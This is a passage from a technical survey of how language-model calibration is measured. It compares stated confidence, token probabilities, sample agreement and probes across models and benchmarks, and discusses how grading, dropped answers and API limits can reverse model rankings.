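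The correction also undid the paper's most striking claim, that ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. On the corrected labels, the rank correlation is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. Cacioli still calls Gemma 2 the least informative model on both datasets, but the paper's table puts Mistral lowest on Natural Questions. Cacioli also warns that the new scorer still rejects some correct answers, and more of them for some models than for others.

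The definition of a correct answer can change how confidence measures rank. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) marked GPT-3.5's trivia answers correct if their wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The probability of the whole answer ranked below the other confidence measures when the required overlap was below 0.2, and above them all when it was above 0.8.

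Biased grading can also create a method reversal. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, states 95% confidence and has a token confidence of 0.60. If the grader marks enough right answers wrong to lower the model's measured accuracy to 67%, the model looks worse calibrated by stated confidence, as its ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.28, but better calibrated by token confidence, as its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.07. This bias is a real concern for open questions, but a much weaker explanation for reversals on multiple-choice tests, where grading only requires comparing letters.

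### Dropped answers

Models asked to state their confidence also sometimes write no number that a program can read, a problem that token probabilities mostly avoid. Evaluators usually leave such replies out, which helps the model if most of them are wrong. Suppose a model always states 90% and is right on 70 of 100 questions, for an ECE of 0.20. If 20 of its replies are unreadable and 16 of those are wrong, it is right on 66 of the remaining 80, and its ECE falls to 0.075. A second model with the same answers and stated confidence but no unreadable replies would still have an ECE of 0.20.

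Unusable replies tend to come from harder questions. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, 7% of the English replies to the stated-confidence prompt did not give both a usable answer and a usable confidence number. When the same models answered with only a letter, they were right on 48% of those questions, compared with 71% of the others. In the African languages, leaving out unusable replies reversed which prompt looked more accurate. On questions where both replies were usable, the models were right 36.5% of the time with the stated-confidence prompt and 35.7% with the letter-only prompt. When unusable replies were counted as wrong, the figures were 33.4% and 35.4%.

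*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of handling missing confidence scores with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The researchers evaluated only the replies that had a score, then only the questions for which every confidence method had enough scores, and then all the replies, with each missing score set to 0. For Qwen, the share of replies with a score ranged from 98% on TriviaQA to 72% on Natural Questions.

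Setting missing scores to 0 can lower a model's ECE, because 0 is the right confidence for a wrong answer. It lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.436 to 0.410 on Natural Questions and from 0.661 to 0.545 on SimpleQA, where Qwen was right only 7% of the time. Qwen had a lower ECE than Ministral on all four datasets under all three treatments. Dropped answers changed ECE by as much as 0.12 in that study, which could reorder closely matched models but did not reorder these two.

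Comparing methods on different sets of questions can also hide a difference between them. Ghosh and colleagues first computed each method's ECE on every question it could score, and the results were almost the same. ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence (1,166 questions), 0.036 for the probe (2,400) and 0.043 for sample agreement (2,451). On the 842 questions that all three methods could score, sample agreement's ECE was nearly twice that of stated confidence.

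The comparison of four models with nearly equal accuracy is less exposed to this problem because all of a model's scores on a question came from a single reply, so a reply that the evaluators couldn't read should be missing under every method. The missing questions may still differ between models.

### A design that separates the causes

An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by having every model answer the same questions once, then using every method to get a confidence score for each answer. This keeps a model's accuracy the same under all the methods.

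For models A and B and methods $s$ and $t$, with $E$ for ECE or the Brier score, the effect of interest is

$$(E_{A,s} - E_{B,s}) - (E_{A,t} - E_{B,t}).$$

This is the interaction between model and method, which is 0.28 in the invented example that opened the discussion of reversals. A reversal also requires model A to lead clearly under one method and model B under the other.

Bootstrap intervals show whether the leads could be due to chance in which questions were sampled. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the models' and methods' results for a question together, and recomputes both leads each time. A reversal counts only if the interval for each lead excludes zero and the leads have opposite signs. Fewer than half of ACE's 265 reversals passed even its looser test, which required a reversal to appear in 95% of the samples.

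The test also needs plenty of questions, and the same number for every model, because ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for a probe on 10,000 answers. In ten random subsets of 500 of those answers, the ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. A well-calibrated model tested on 500 answers could therefore look worse than a slightly miscalibrated one tested on 10,000.

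The evaluator should then repeat the comparison with each suspected cause removed:

| Suspected cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare models within a few points of each other, and report whether each score is too high or too low |
| Level of the scores | Recalibrate every model and method with the same number of separate labelled questions, then compare Brier scores and AUROC |
| Bins and repeated values | Change the number of bins, and use stepwise curves |
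| Grading | Have people check a sample of each model's answers without seeing which model wrote them |
| Dropped answers | Use only questions with scores for every model and method, then repeat with all questions and several rules for missing scores |

If a reversal in the Brier score disappears after recalibration, as the one between stated confidence and P(True) did on TriviaQA for three open models, the methods differed mainly in how high their scores were. If the reversal remains, the methods probably differ in which answers receive low scores. Recalibration must be repeated within each bootstrap sample, or the intervals will be too narrow. The published comparison should also include the prompt and scoring details on Kim and Kang's checklist.

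With more than a few models, a rank correlation summarizes how far two methods agree. It is 1 if they put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. For stated and token ECE, it is 1 among the seven Qwen3 models that differ widely in accuracy and −0.8 among the four models of nearly equal accuracy. The −0.8 is weak evidence because four models have only 24 possible orders, and two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six. The evidence for reversals among those four models comes from the size of the individual leads. A convincing rank correlation would need a much larger group of models with similar accuracy.

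## Which methods closed APIs allow, and how this shapes comparisons

Evaluators choose a method partly by what the model's API allows. Closed APIs always allow stated confidence and sample agreement, but never probes. Token confidence is available only for some closed models, because some return token probabilities, others don't, and some return them only when their reasoning is switched off.

### What each provider returns

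OpenAI's reference page for its chat API, *Create chat completion*, describes a "logprobs" setting that returns the log probability of each token in the reply. According to a copy of the specification on another site, also titled *Create chat completion*, developers can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

Twenty alternatives are enough for most forms of token confidence, because they nearly always include the option letters of a multiple-choice question, or "True" and "False" for P(True). But the API returns probabilities only for text the model generates, so an evaluator can't supply an answer and read its probability after different prompts, the way Kim and Kang did with open models.

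OpenAI warns on the same page that support for each setting varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. The warning also appears in a later version of the page, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while others report getting probabilities from GPT-5.1. One of them found that asking GPT-5.1 for alternatives, without also asking the API to include log probabilities, produced a normal reply with no probabilities. A blank in a published table could therefore result from how someone wrote the request.

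For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI allowed token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. Evaluators who want token confidence from these models have to test them without reasoning, which may give different and less accurate answers. If they compare that score with the confidence the model states when reasoning is on, both the elicitation method and the reasoning setting differ. Some newer models can't switch reasoning off. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra accepts a reasoning effort of "none", but the lowest setting for GPT-6.1 Sol is "low". If the older rule still holds, Sol never returns token probabilities.

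The restrictions also affect sample agreement, which depends on temperature. A user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 and learned from the error message that it accepts only 1. Users in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, concluded that reasoning models generally allow no control over sampling, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off. The simplest remedy is to run every model at a temperature of 1.

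For the other providers, the evidence comes from researchers who tried to get token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not return them. A table in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (May 2025) has token-probability scores for Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 and for Grok-2 and Grok-3, but none for Claude, DeepSeek or OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. The missing scores are weak evidence that an API doesn't provide usable probabilities, because the table also has none for three Gemma 3 models, whose weights Google has released. But for DeepSeek, the paper states that the token probabilities received were not valid.

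| Provider | Token probabilities | Alternatives per token | Reasoning models | Temperature | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From some models | Up to 20 | Excluded in the GPT-5 series while reasoning is on; unknown for GPT-6 | Fixed at 1 for some reasoning models | Late 2026; users' tests are older |
| Anthropic | None | None | None | Unknown | 2026 |
| Google | None from Gemini 3.1 Pro; available from Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 | Unknown | Unknown beyond Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unknown | 2026; May 2025 for older models |
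| xAI | Available from Grok-2 and Grok-3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | May 2025 |
| DeepSeek | None valid | Unknown | None valid | Unknown | May 2025 |
| Open-weight models, run by the evaluator | All | Whole vocabulary | Included | Any | Follows from having the weights |

"Unknown" means that this evidence does not settle the point, and the entries from May 2025 may be out of date. DeepSeek's row describes only its API, but the company also releases weights, so an evaluator with enough hardware can run the models and read every probability.

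### Three responses to missing scores

An evaluator cannot use token scores to compare all six models that were nearly equal in accuracy on MMLU-Pro in May 2025, because two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's chat model, have no token scores.

One option is to use stated confidence for all six. This makes the comparison fair, but it favours developers who train their models to state good numbers, and it can't reveal reversals such as the one token confidence produced for Grok-3.

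Another option is to leave out the models that lack a token score. Ranked by the ECE of their stated confidence, DeepSeek (0.112) and Claude (0.119) come second and third behind Grok-3. Without them, Llama 4 Maverick (0.131) moves from fourth place to second. The exclusions are systematic, since they depend on the provider and often on whether the model uses reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning model would also drop out, even though its stated ECE of 0.055 was lower than that of any Google or xAI model in the study.

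Leaving models out can also distort comparisons between methods. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* compares the methods by their averages over all 80 models, but the average for token confidence can include only the models that have token scores.

The remaining option is to take the best available score for each model, which mixes the methods:

| Comparison | GPT-4.1: ECE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: ECE | Apparent leader |
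|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence for GPT-4.1, stated for Claude | 0.074 | 0.119 | GPT-4.1, by 0.045 |
| Stated confidence for both | 0.176 | 0.119 | Claude, by 0.057 |

The models' accuracies were 79.1% and 78.2%, so accuracy explains little of this. The study's text and table are inconsistent about GPT-4.1's token calibration, but the example doesn't depend on that figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash would also look better calibrated than Claude in a mixed table (0.091 against 0.119) but worse by stated confidence (0.177 against 0.119).

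Comparing one model's token confidence with another's stated confidence can make the first model look worse. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.748 by stated confidence and 0.684 by token confidence, while Claude's was 0.755 by stated confidence. A table that mixed the two methods would make GPT-4.1 look better on ECE but worse on AUROC than a table that used stated confidence for both models.

An evaluator also cannot estimate the missing score from similar models. Among the four models that have both scores, moving from stated to token confidence changed ECE by between −0.102 (GPT-4.1) and +0.083 (Grok-3). Applying those changes to Claude's stated-confidence ECE of 0.119 gives a token ECE between 0.017 and 0.202, so Claude could be the best or the worst calibrated of the five models.

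### How stated confidence became the usual choice

Most published comparisons of closed models now use stated confidence, and some authors say this is because they can't access token probabilities. For *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,000 questions on subjects such as river dynamics and dam design. They asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 because most closed models, such as GPT-5, do not provide token probabilities. They also thought stated confidence was closer to practical use.

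Hu and colleagues measured the confidence of only two of their sixteen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-4-32B. They chose their method because of the limits of closed models, but GLM is open, so they could also have read its token probabilities. That would have been worthwhile because GLM gave its top rating to 81.4% of its answers, leaving most of them tied.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a much better-known benchmark, helped make the practice standard. It contains 2,500 very hard questions collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Its prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, then extracts the answer and the confidence and compares the answer with the key. If the reply contains no confidence, o3-mini records 100%.

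Phan and colleagues report the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. *AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether models stand by their own judgements, sets out a version of the calculation. It sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into bins of 50, and computes

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m)^2}.$$

The symbols are the same as for ECE. With the same bins, RMS error is never lower than ECE. For example, two bins of equal size with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 have an ECE of 0.15 and an RMS error of 0.158. Figures from the two measures therefore should not be ranked together.

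*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science, follows Humanity's Last Exam in computing RMS calibration error. The models it tests state their confidence while writing a proof, before a verifier accepts or rejects it.

### What Humanity's Last Exam can show about calibration

These are the early-2025 results on the text-only questions, which all eight models answered:

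| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Used to select the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73% | No |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | 80% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 83% | Yes |
| o1 | 7.8% | 84% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 87% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 88% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.2% | 89% | No |

The results show that these models stated far too much confidence on questions they couldn't answer, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about a hard technical problem. The ranking of the models is harder to interpret, because when almost every answer is wrong, the calibration error is close to the average stated confidence. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how much confidence each model stated, and a model that stated 5% for every answer would have come first by a wide margin.

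The last column points to a more serious problem. Phan and colleagues kept a question only if a group of leading models all got it wrong, though they let one model be right on multiple-choice questions to allow for a lucky guess. This kind of filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 200 are wrong, as perfect calibration predicts. If an exam keeps only those 200 questions and the model answers them the same way again, its confidence will be 80% and its accuracy will be zero.

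The four models used in the filter had an average error of 85.5%, compared with 81% for the other four. This is only weak evidence that the filter penalizes the models used in it, because three of the other four are reasoning models and only one of the filter models is. The filter is less unfair to models that weren't used in it, since they could in principle recognize that the questions are unusually hard.

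Small gaps in the table mean little, because adding the questions with images puts Grok 2 ahead of GPT-4o (87% calibration error against 89%) and o1 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (83% against 84%). The rule for missing confidence could also matter. It records 100% for a reply without a number, which is close to the worst possible score when over 85% of answers are wrong.

Flawed questions inflate the figures too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions and tested newer models on both versions. The calibration error fell from 45% to 36% for GPT-5.2, from 56% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 73% to 63% for Grok-4.1, so the order of the three did not change. But on the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 ended up equal, with GPT-5.2's error falling from 63% to 28% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 70% to 28%.

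*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) disputes Phan and colleagues' treatment of high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, using two extreme cases. A model that invents every answer but states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the maximum error. Ranking models by calibration error therefore does not rank them by how often they make things up.

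### What ConfidenceBench adds

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It uses 200 private multiple-choice questions, none of them chosen because a model had answered it wrongly. A quarter test spatial reasoning, a quarter test precise arithmetic, a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text, and a quarter ask about practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The 15 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave an answer and a probability for each question in three separate runs, all at a temperature of 1.

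These are nine of the results, with those of a human volunteer:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
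| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models scored worse. Those five were more accurate than random guessing, but their overconfidence worsened their scores by more than the extra accuracy improved them.

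The large differences between models are convincing. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was much less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro's on both ECE and Brier score, and the gaps were many times larger than the variation between runs. Among the better models, the ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5 has the lowest ECE but ranks third on Brier score, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Sonnet 4.5 but a worse ECE.

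The variation between runs also understates the uncertainty, because every run used the same 200 questions. With a different 200 of the same kind, an accuracy of 76% would typically change by about three percentage points, and the calibration figures would change too. The human result comes from one volunteer, who did a single run with internet access and one minute per question.

Refusals affect the scores for reasons that have little to do with calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so that a model can't improve its score by declining hard questions. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and most refusals across the models were to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. Each refusal has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875, worse than Nano's average, but tends to lower ECE because random answers are correct 25% of the time on average.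 Claude and the Gemini 3 models almost never refused, so part of the gap between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's may reflect copyright policy.

ConfidenceBench can show which models' percentages to trust on short questions like these, but not which model would lead by token confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, which may come too late for some of the models. OpenAI lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, after which outsiders can't measure them again by any method. These models account for five of the 15 entries because GPT-5 appears at three levels of reasoning.

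### Borrowing another model's probabilities

Researchers have also tried using a surrogate model to supply the missing probabilities. When Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) ran the tests in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, neither GPT-4 nor Claude 1.3 returned token probabilities. The researchers gave the same multiple-choice question to GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, kept GPT-4's answer, and used the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence score.

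This worked surprisingly well for finding mistakes. On 12 datasets, the surrogate's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, on average, than the models' own stated confidence did. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. But the borrowed scores also turned the ranking of the three closed models upside down:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, own stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's probability |
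|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Claude 1.3 | 65.5% | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.514 | 0.708 |

In the last column, all three models received the same confidence score from Llama 2 on each question, so their results can differ only in which questions they got right and don't measure any model's ability to judge its own answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a surrogate works better when the two models succeed on the same questions. GPT-3.5 may rank first simply because its mistakes were the most like Llama 2's.

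Confidence scores borrowed from a surrogate model would be an even stranger measure of a closed model's calibration, because they don't depend on the closed model's answers. If GPT-4 switched its answer from A to B, the probability taken from Llama 2 would stay the same. A closed model could also seem less calibrated because it had become more accurate. If the surrogate's average confidence is 70%, a closed model that is right 70% of the time could look perfectly calibrated, but if its accuracy rose to 90%, its ECE would be at least 0.20.

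Mixing in a tiny amount of the surrogate's score causes a subtler version of the problem. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half its answers. Adding 0.1% of Llama 2's probability to each stated number broke the ties and raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.646 to 0.692. The numbers hardly changed, so ECE would hardly change either, but the improvement in AUROC comes from Llama 2. The gain is useful to a developer building an error detector, but an evaluator who credits it to GPT-4 would be mistaken, because the score reflects both models. When Xia and colleagues studied the effect of model size, they avoided a similar mistake by leaving out a method that relies on a second model.

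### The case for wider access

OpenAI's error message doesn't explain why the company withholds token probabilities for its reasoning models. Shrivastava and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both had to work around missing probabilities, and neither group cites an explanation from a provider. Providers may worry that detailed probabilities would help competitors copy their models, since the probabilities reveal more than the text does, but this is a guess.

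Shrivastava and colleagues argue that providers should release token probabilities, because stated confidence alone is usually too coarse to give good estimates. Releasing them would also help with comparisons between models, because an outsider who can measure only stated confidence can't check whether one model's lead in calibration holds under token confidence. Results for models of similar accuracy suggest that it often won't.

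Evaluators would not need full public access to check this. P(True) requires two probabilities per answer, so a test the size of ConfidenceBench would need 400 numbers per model. A provider could give them to a few approved evaluators, or run the test itself under an agreed protocol and publish only the ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Copying a model from so little information would be hard. Publishing only the summary would require more trust in the provider, because outsiders could not check the prompt or the grading.

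The benefit would be smaller for reasoning models, because their answer probabilities and P(True) scores often saturate. Probabilities averaged over the whole response carry more information, but computing the averages also requires the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which a provider that hides the reasoning may be unwilling to release. The provider could still compute the averages itself and return one number per answer.

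## Whether the methods measure the same thing

With full access to every model, evaluators could rank the models using every method, but which ranking they should believe would still depend on what a confidence score measures.

A model may have a single underlying confidence in each answer, which the elicitation methods measure with varying accuracy. If so, rankings reverse because some methods distort the measurement, and a good enough method would give the true ranking. Alternatively, calibration may be a property of a model together with the method that produced its scores. In that case, "Grok-3 is better calibrated than GPT-4.1" is incomplete unless it names the method, and there is no ranking of models independent of method.

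Calibration is defined by comparing scores with outcomes, and a model has no scores until someone elicits them, which seems to favour the model-and-method view. This isn't decisive, since reading a temperature also requires a thermometer, yet the temperature exists without one. A bigger problem for the single-confidence view is how to recognize the best method. An evaluator can't simply pick the method with the lowest calibration error, because an accurate reading of an overconfident model's confidence will have a high error. A method with a low error may be correcting the confidence instead of reading it.

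The best method also differs between models. Yang and colleagues compared probes with other methods on three open models. For Olmo-3-7B, they found that a probe had a lower Brier score than raw stated confidence or raw P(True) on all seven datasets. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence had the lowest Brier score of the three on five datasets, and the probe had the lowest on the other two. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the better signal could change with the prompt even when the answers stayed the same, so the "method" in the model-and-method view has to include the prompt.

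If the methods measure the same quantity and distort only its level, their scores should rank answers in much the same order, and recalibration should remove most of the disagreement. If they measure different quantities, the rankings should differ too.

### One answer or the whole question

Two scores can also disagree because one measures confidence in a particular answer and the other measures the model's chance of answering the question correctly. Suppose a model names Ulan Bator as the capital of Mongolia 70% of the time and some other city otherwise. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.7, but once it has written "Astana", its confidence in that answer should be close to 0.

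Yang and colleagues use "capability calibration" for how well confidence matches the chance of solving the question (question-level calibration), and "response calibration" for how well it matches the correctness of one answer (answer-level calibration). They prove that the question-level Brier loss equals the expected answer-level loss minus the variance of correctness.

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives a confidence of 0.7, its loss is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ for a right answer and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ for a wrong one. Its expected answer-level loss is therefore $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. The question-level loss is 0 because the model's confidence equals its accuracy. The whole answer-level loss comes from the randomness of which answer the model gives, and it equals the variance of correctness, $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

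The reverse can also happen. A perfect checker, which scores every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, has an answer-level loss of 0. But using one of its scores as an estimate of the model's chance of solving this question gives an expected squared error of 0.21.

ECE can hide the difference between whether a particular answer is right and the model's chance of answering the question correctly. If a score depends only on the question, its ECE is the same against either target, given enough questions, because the share of right answers in a bin estimates the average chance of a right answer there.

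Each elicitation method has versions for both targets:

| Method | Confidence in one answer | Confidence of solving the question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Probability of the answer's tokens, or P(True) with the answer shown | Probability of "Yes" when asked whether it can answer the question |
| Stated confidence | Percentage for an answer the model has given | Percentage for a question it has not yet answered |
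| Sample agreement | Share of samples that match the scored answer | Share that back the most common answer |
| Probe | Reads the end of the answer, with that answer's correctness as its label | Reads the end of the question, with the share of right answers as its label |

A method's name therefore doesn't show which target a study used. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows each model its own full answer before asking for stated confidence or P(True), while Yang and colleagues show only the question. A score can also fail to measure its intended target. If the most common answer is wrong, the share of responses that give it is a poor measure of the chance of success. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence often barely changes when the answer does.

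The variance depends only on the model and the questions, so the choice of target can change how models rank but shouldn't change which method is best for a given model, except by chance. Yang and colleagues repeatedly simulated grading against one sampled answer per question, and in six of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the best method could differ from the one found by the question-level comparison.

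### Two signals and the decision to abstain

A confidence score can be tested without knowing whether the model's answers are right, by checking whether it predicts the model's decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested which scores predict when a model will decline to answer. The researchers gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. Each model first had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability of that option, adjusted by a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, each model saw its answer and picked one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", to rate its confidence. Both scores were therefore answer-level. The researchers then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

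| Model | Correlation between scores | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Gain from adding stated | Gain from adding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The AUROCs measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns concern abstention. They show how much pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of a regression's fit, rises when one score is added to a regression that already includes the other score and the question's difficulty, wording and Wikipedia coverage. For every model, each score adds information the other lacks, and all eight gains are statistically significant.

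This is consistent with the single-confidence view, because two noisy measurements of the same quantity would also predict better together than either does alone. It is harder to explain on that view why stated confidence predicted abstention about as well as token confidence did, despite being much worse at separating right from wrong answers. With the same controls, the pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.175 for stated and 0.143 for token confidence in Gemma, 0.148 and 0.153 in GPT-4o, and 0.125 and 0.121 in Qwen. Stated confidence was clearly worse only in DeepSeek (0.147 against 0.191). If stated confidence were just a noisier measurement of the same quantity, the noise should have weakened both kinds of prediction, unless it also affected the decision to abstain.

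Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both scores partly reflect a richer internal state. In Gemma, a linear model of the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token confidence. Adding either score to the activations as a predictor hardly improved the prediction of the other. These results are as consistent with two separate confidence signals as with one, because a language model computes everything it writes from its activations, which contain thousands of numbers and could hold both signals.

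The researchers also changed Gemma's activations directly by adding or subtracting a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Abstention ranged from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other, which is good evidence that some confidence-related signal drives the decision to abstain. However, they had defined high-confidence trials as those where the best option had a large lead over abstaining, so the direction may partly represent willingness to answer.

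The study also contains a ranking reversal, but recalibrating only the token scores exaggerated it. DeepSeek had the lowest ECE of the four models by stated confidence (0.159) and the highest by recalibrated token confidence (0.107). Five of the six pairs of models changed order in this comparison, but only two do when both methods use raw scores.

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), makes a stronger case that stated confidence and token confidence are two different quantities. Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two datasets, comparing how well each measure predicted the later choice to answer or abstain with how well it predicted correctness. Stated confidence on a verbal scale had a higher AUROC for the choice than for correctness, by a median of 0.13. For adjusted token confidence, the median difference was 0.02.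 Kumaran then removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token confidence. The remainder still predicted abstention but was little better than chance at predicting correctness. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness.

Kumaran infers that stated confidence mainly expresses how ready the model is to commit to its answer. If he is right, better prompts or scales won't make it measure the same thing as token confidence. The result doesn't show whether training would.

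### Separate directions in the activations

Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the two signals inside Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model either only to solve a problem or only to rate its confidence that it could. They fitted a linear probe to the activations under the first prompt to predict the model's accuracy on the question, measured over 50 samples, and a separate probe to the activations under the second to predict the stated confidence. Both quantities apply to the question rather than to a particular answer.

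The weights of each probe define a direction in the activations. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions line up, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In Qwen2.5-7B without post-training, the cosine similarity between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, although the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence on new questions.

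A value near 0 is expected for two unrelated directions, because almost any two random directions among thousands of activations are nearly at right angles. It doesn't prove the signals are independent, since probes that use different directions can still give correlated scores. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each signal from a shared set of activations. Removing the ten accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the variance that the other probe could explain. The best-matched combinations of the two sets still had a correlation of up to 0.40, so the overlap was small but not zero.

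Miao and Ungar built a second pair of directions by contrasting high and low values of each quantity. The cosine similarity between these two directions also depended on the prompt. It reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply.

Miao and Ungar argue that the model holds a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to report it, which fits the single-confidence view. As evidence, they used the accuracy probe to steer the model's stated confidence on each question, which cut Mistral's ECE on mathematics from 0.351 to 0.033. But the probe was trained on correctness labels, so the experiment shows that the activations can be used to predict accuracy, not that the model has its own estimate that it could have reported. The separate directions fit the model-and-method view at least as well.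 Larger models may also be organized differently.

Simple correlations between methods give mixed evidence. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports rank correlations averaging above 0.8 between token and stated scores, on tasks such as deciding whether a text is unsafe. That is much higher than the 0.32 to 0.43 in the abstention study. The task may explain part of the difference. If both scores are high for texts the model calls unsafe and low for the rest, they will correlate strongly even if they disagree within each group.

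At the other extreme, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between stated confidence and their other two signals in small Qwen2.5 models. Their different ways of asking for stated confidence also barely agreed with one another. A number from 0 to 100 correlated at 0.13 with a choice among five labels, and at −0.07 with a decision to answer or pass. If two equally reliable measures with independent errors correlate at 0.13, neither can correlate above about 0.36 with the thing they both measure. The low correlation with the other signals may therefore mean only that stated confidence was noisy in these models. Over 87% of the numbers the models gave were 90 or higher.

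Training can bring the methods closer together. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes stated confidence as a readout of uncertainty that is spread through the model's internal states, and reports that training cut Llama-3-8B's average overconfidence from 0.523 to 0.045. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774, while training on shuffled targets left it at chance. However, the trained model almost always stated 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. This was Cacioli's second attempt, after the version planned in advance had failed.

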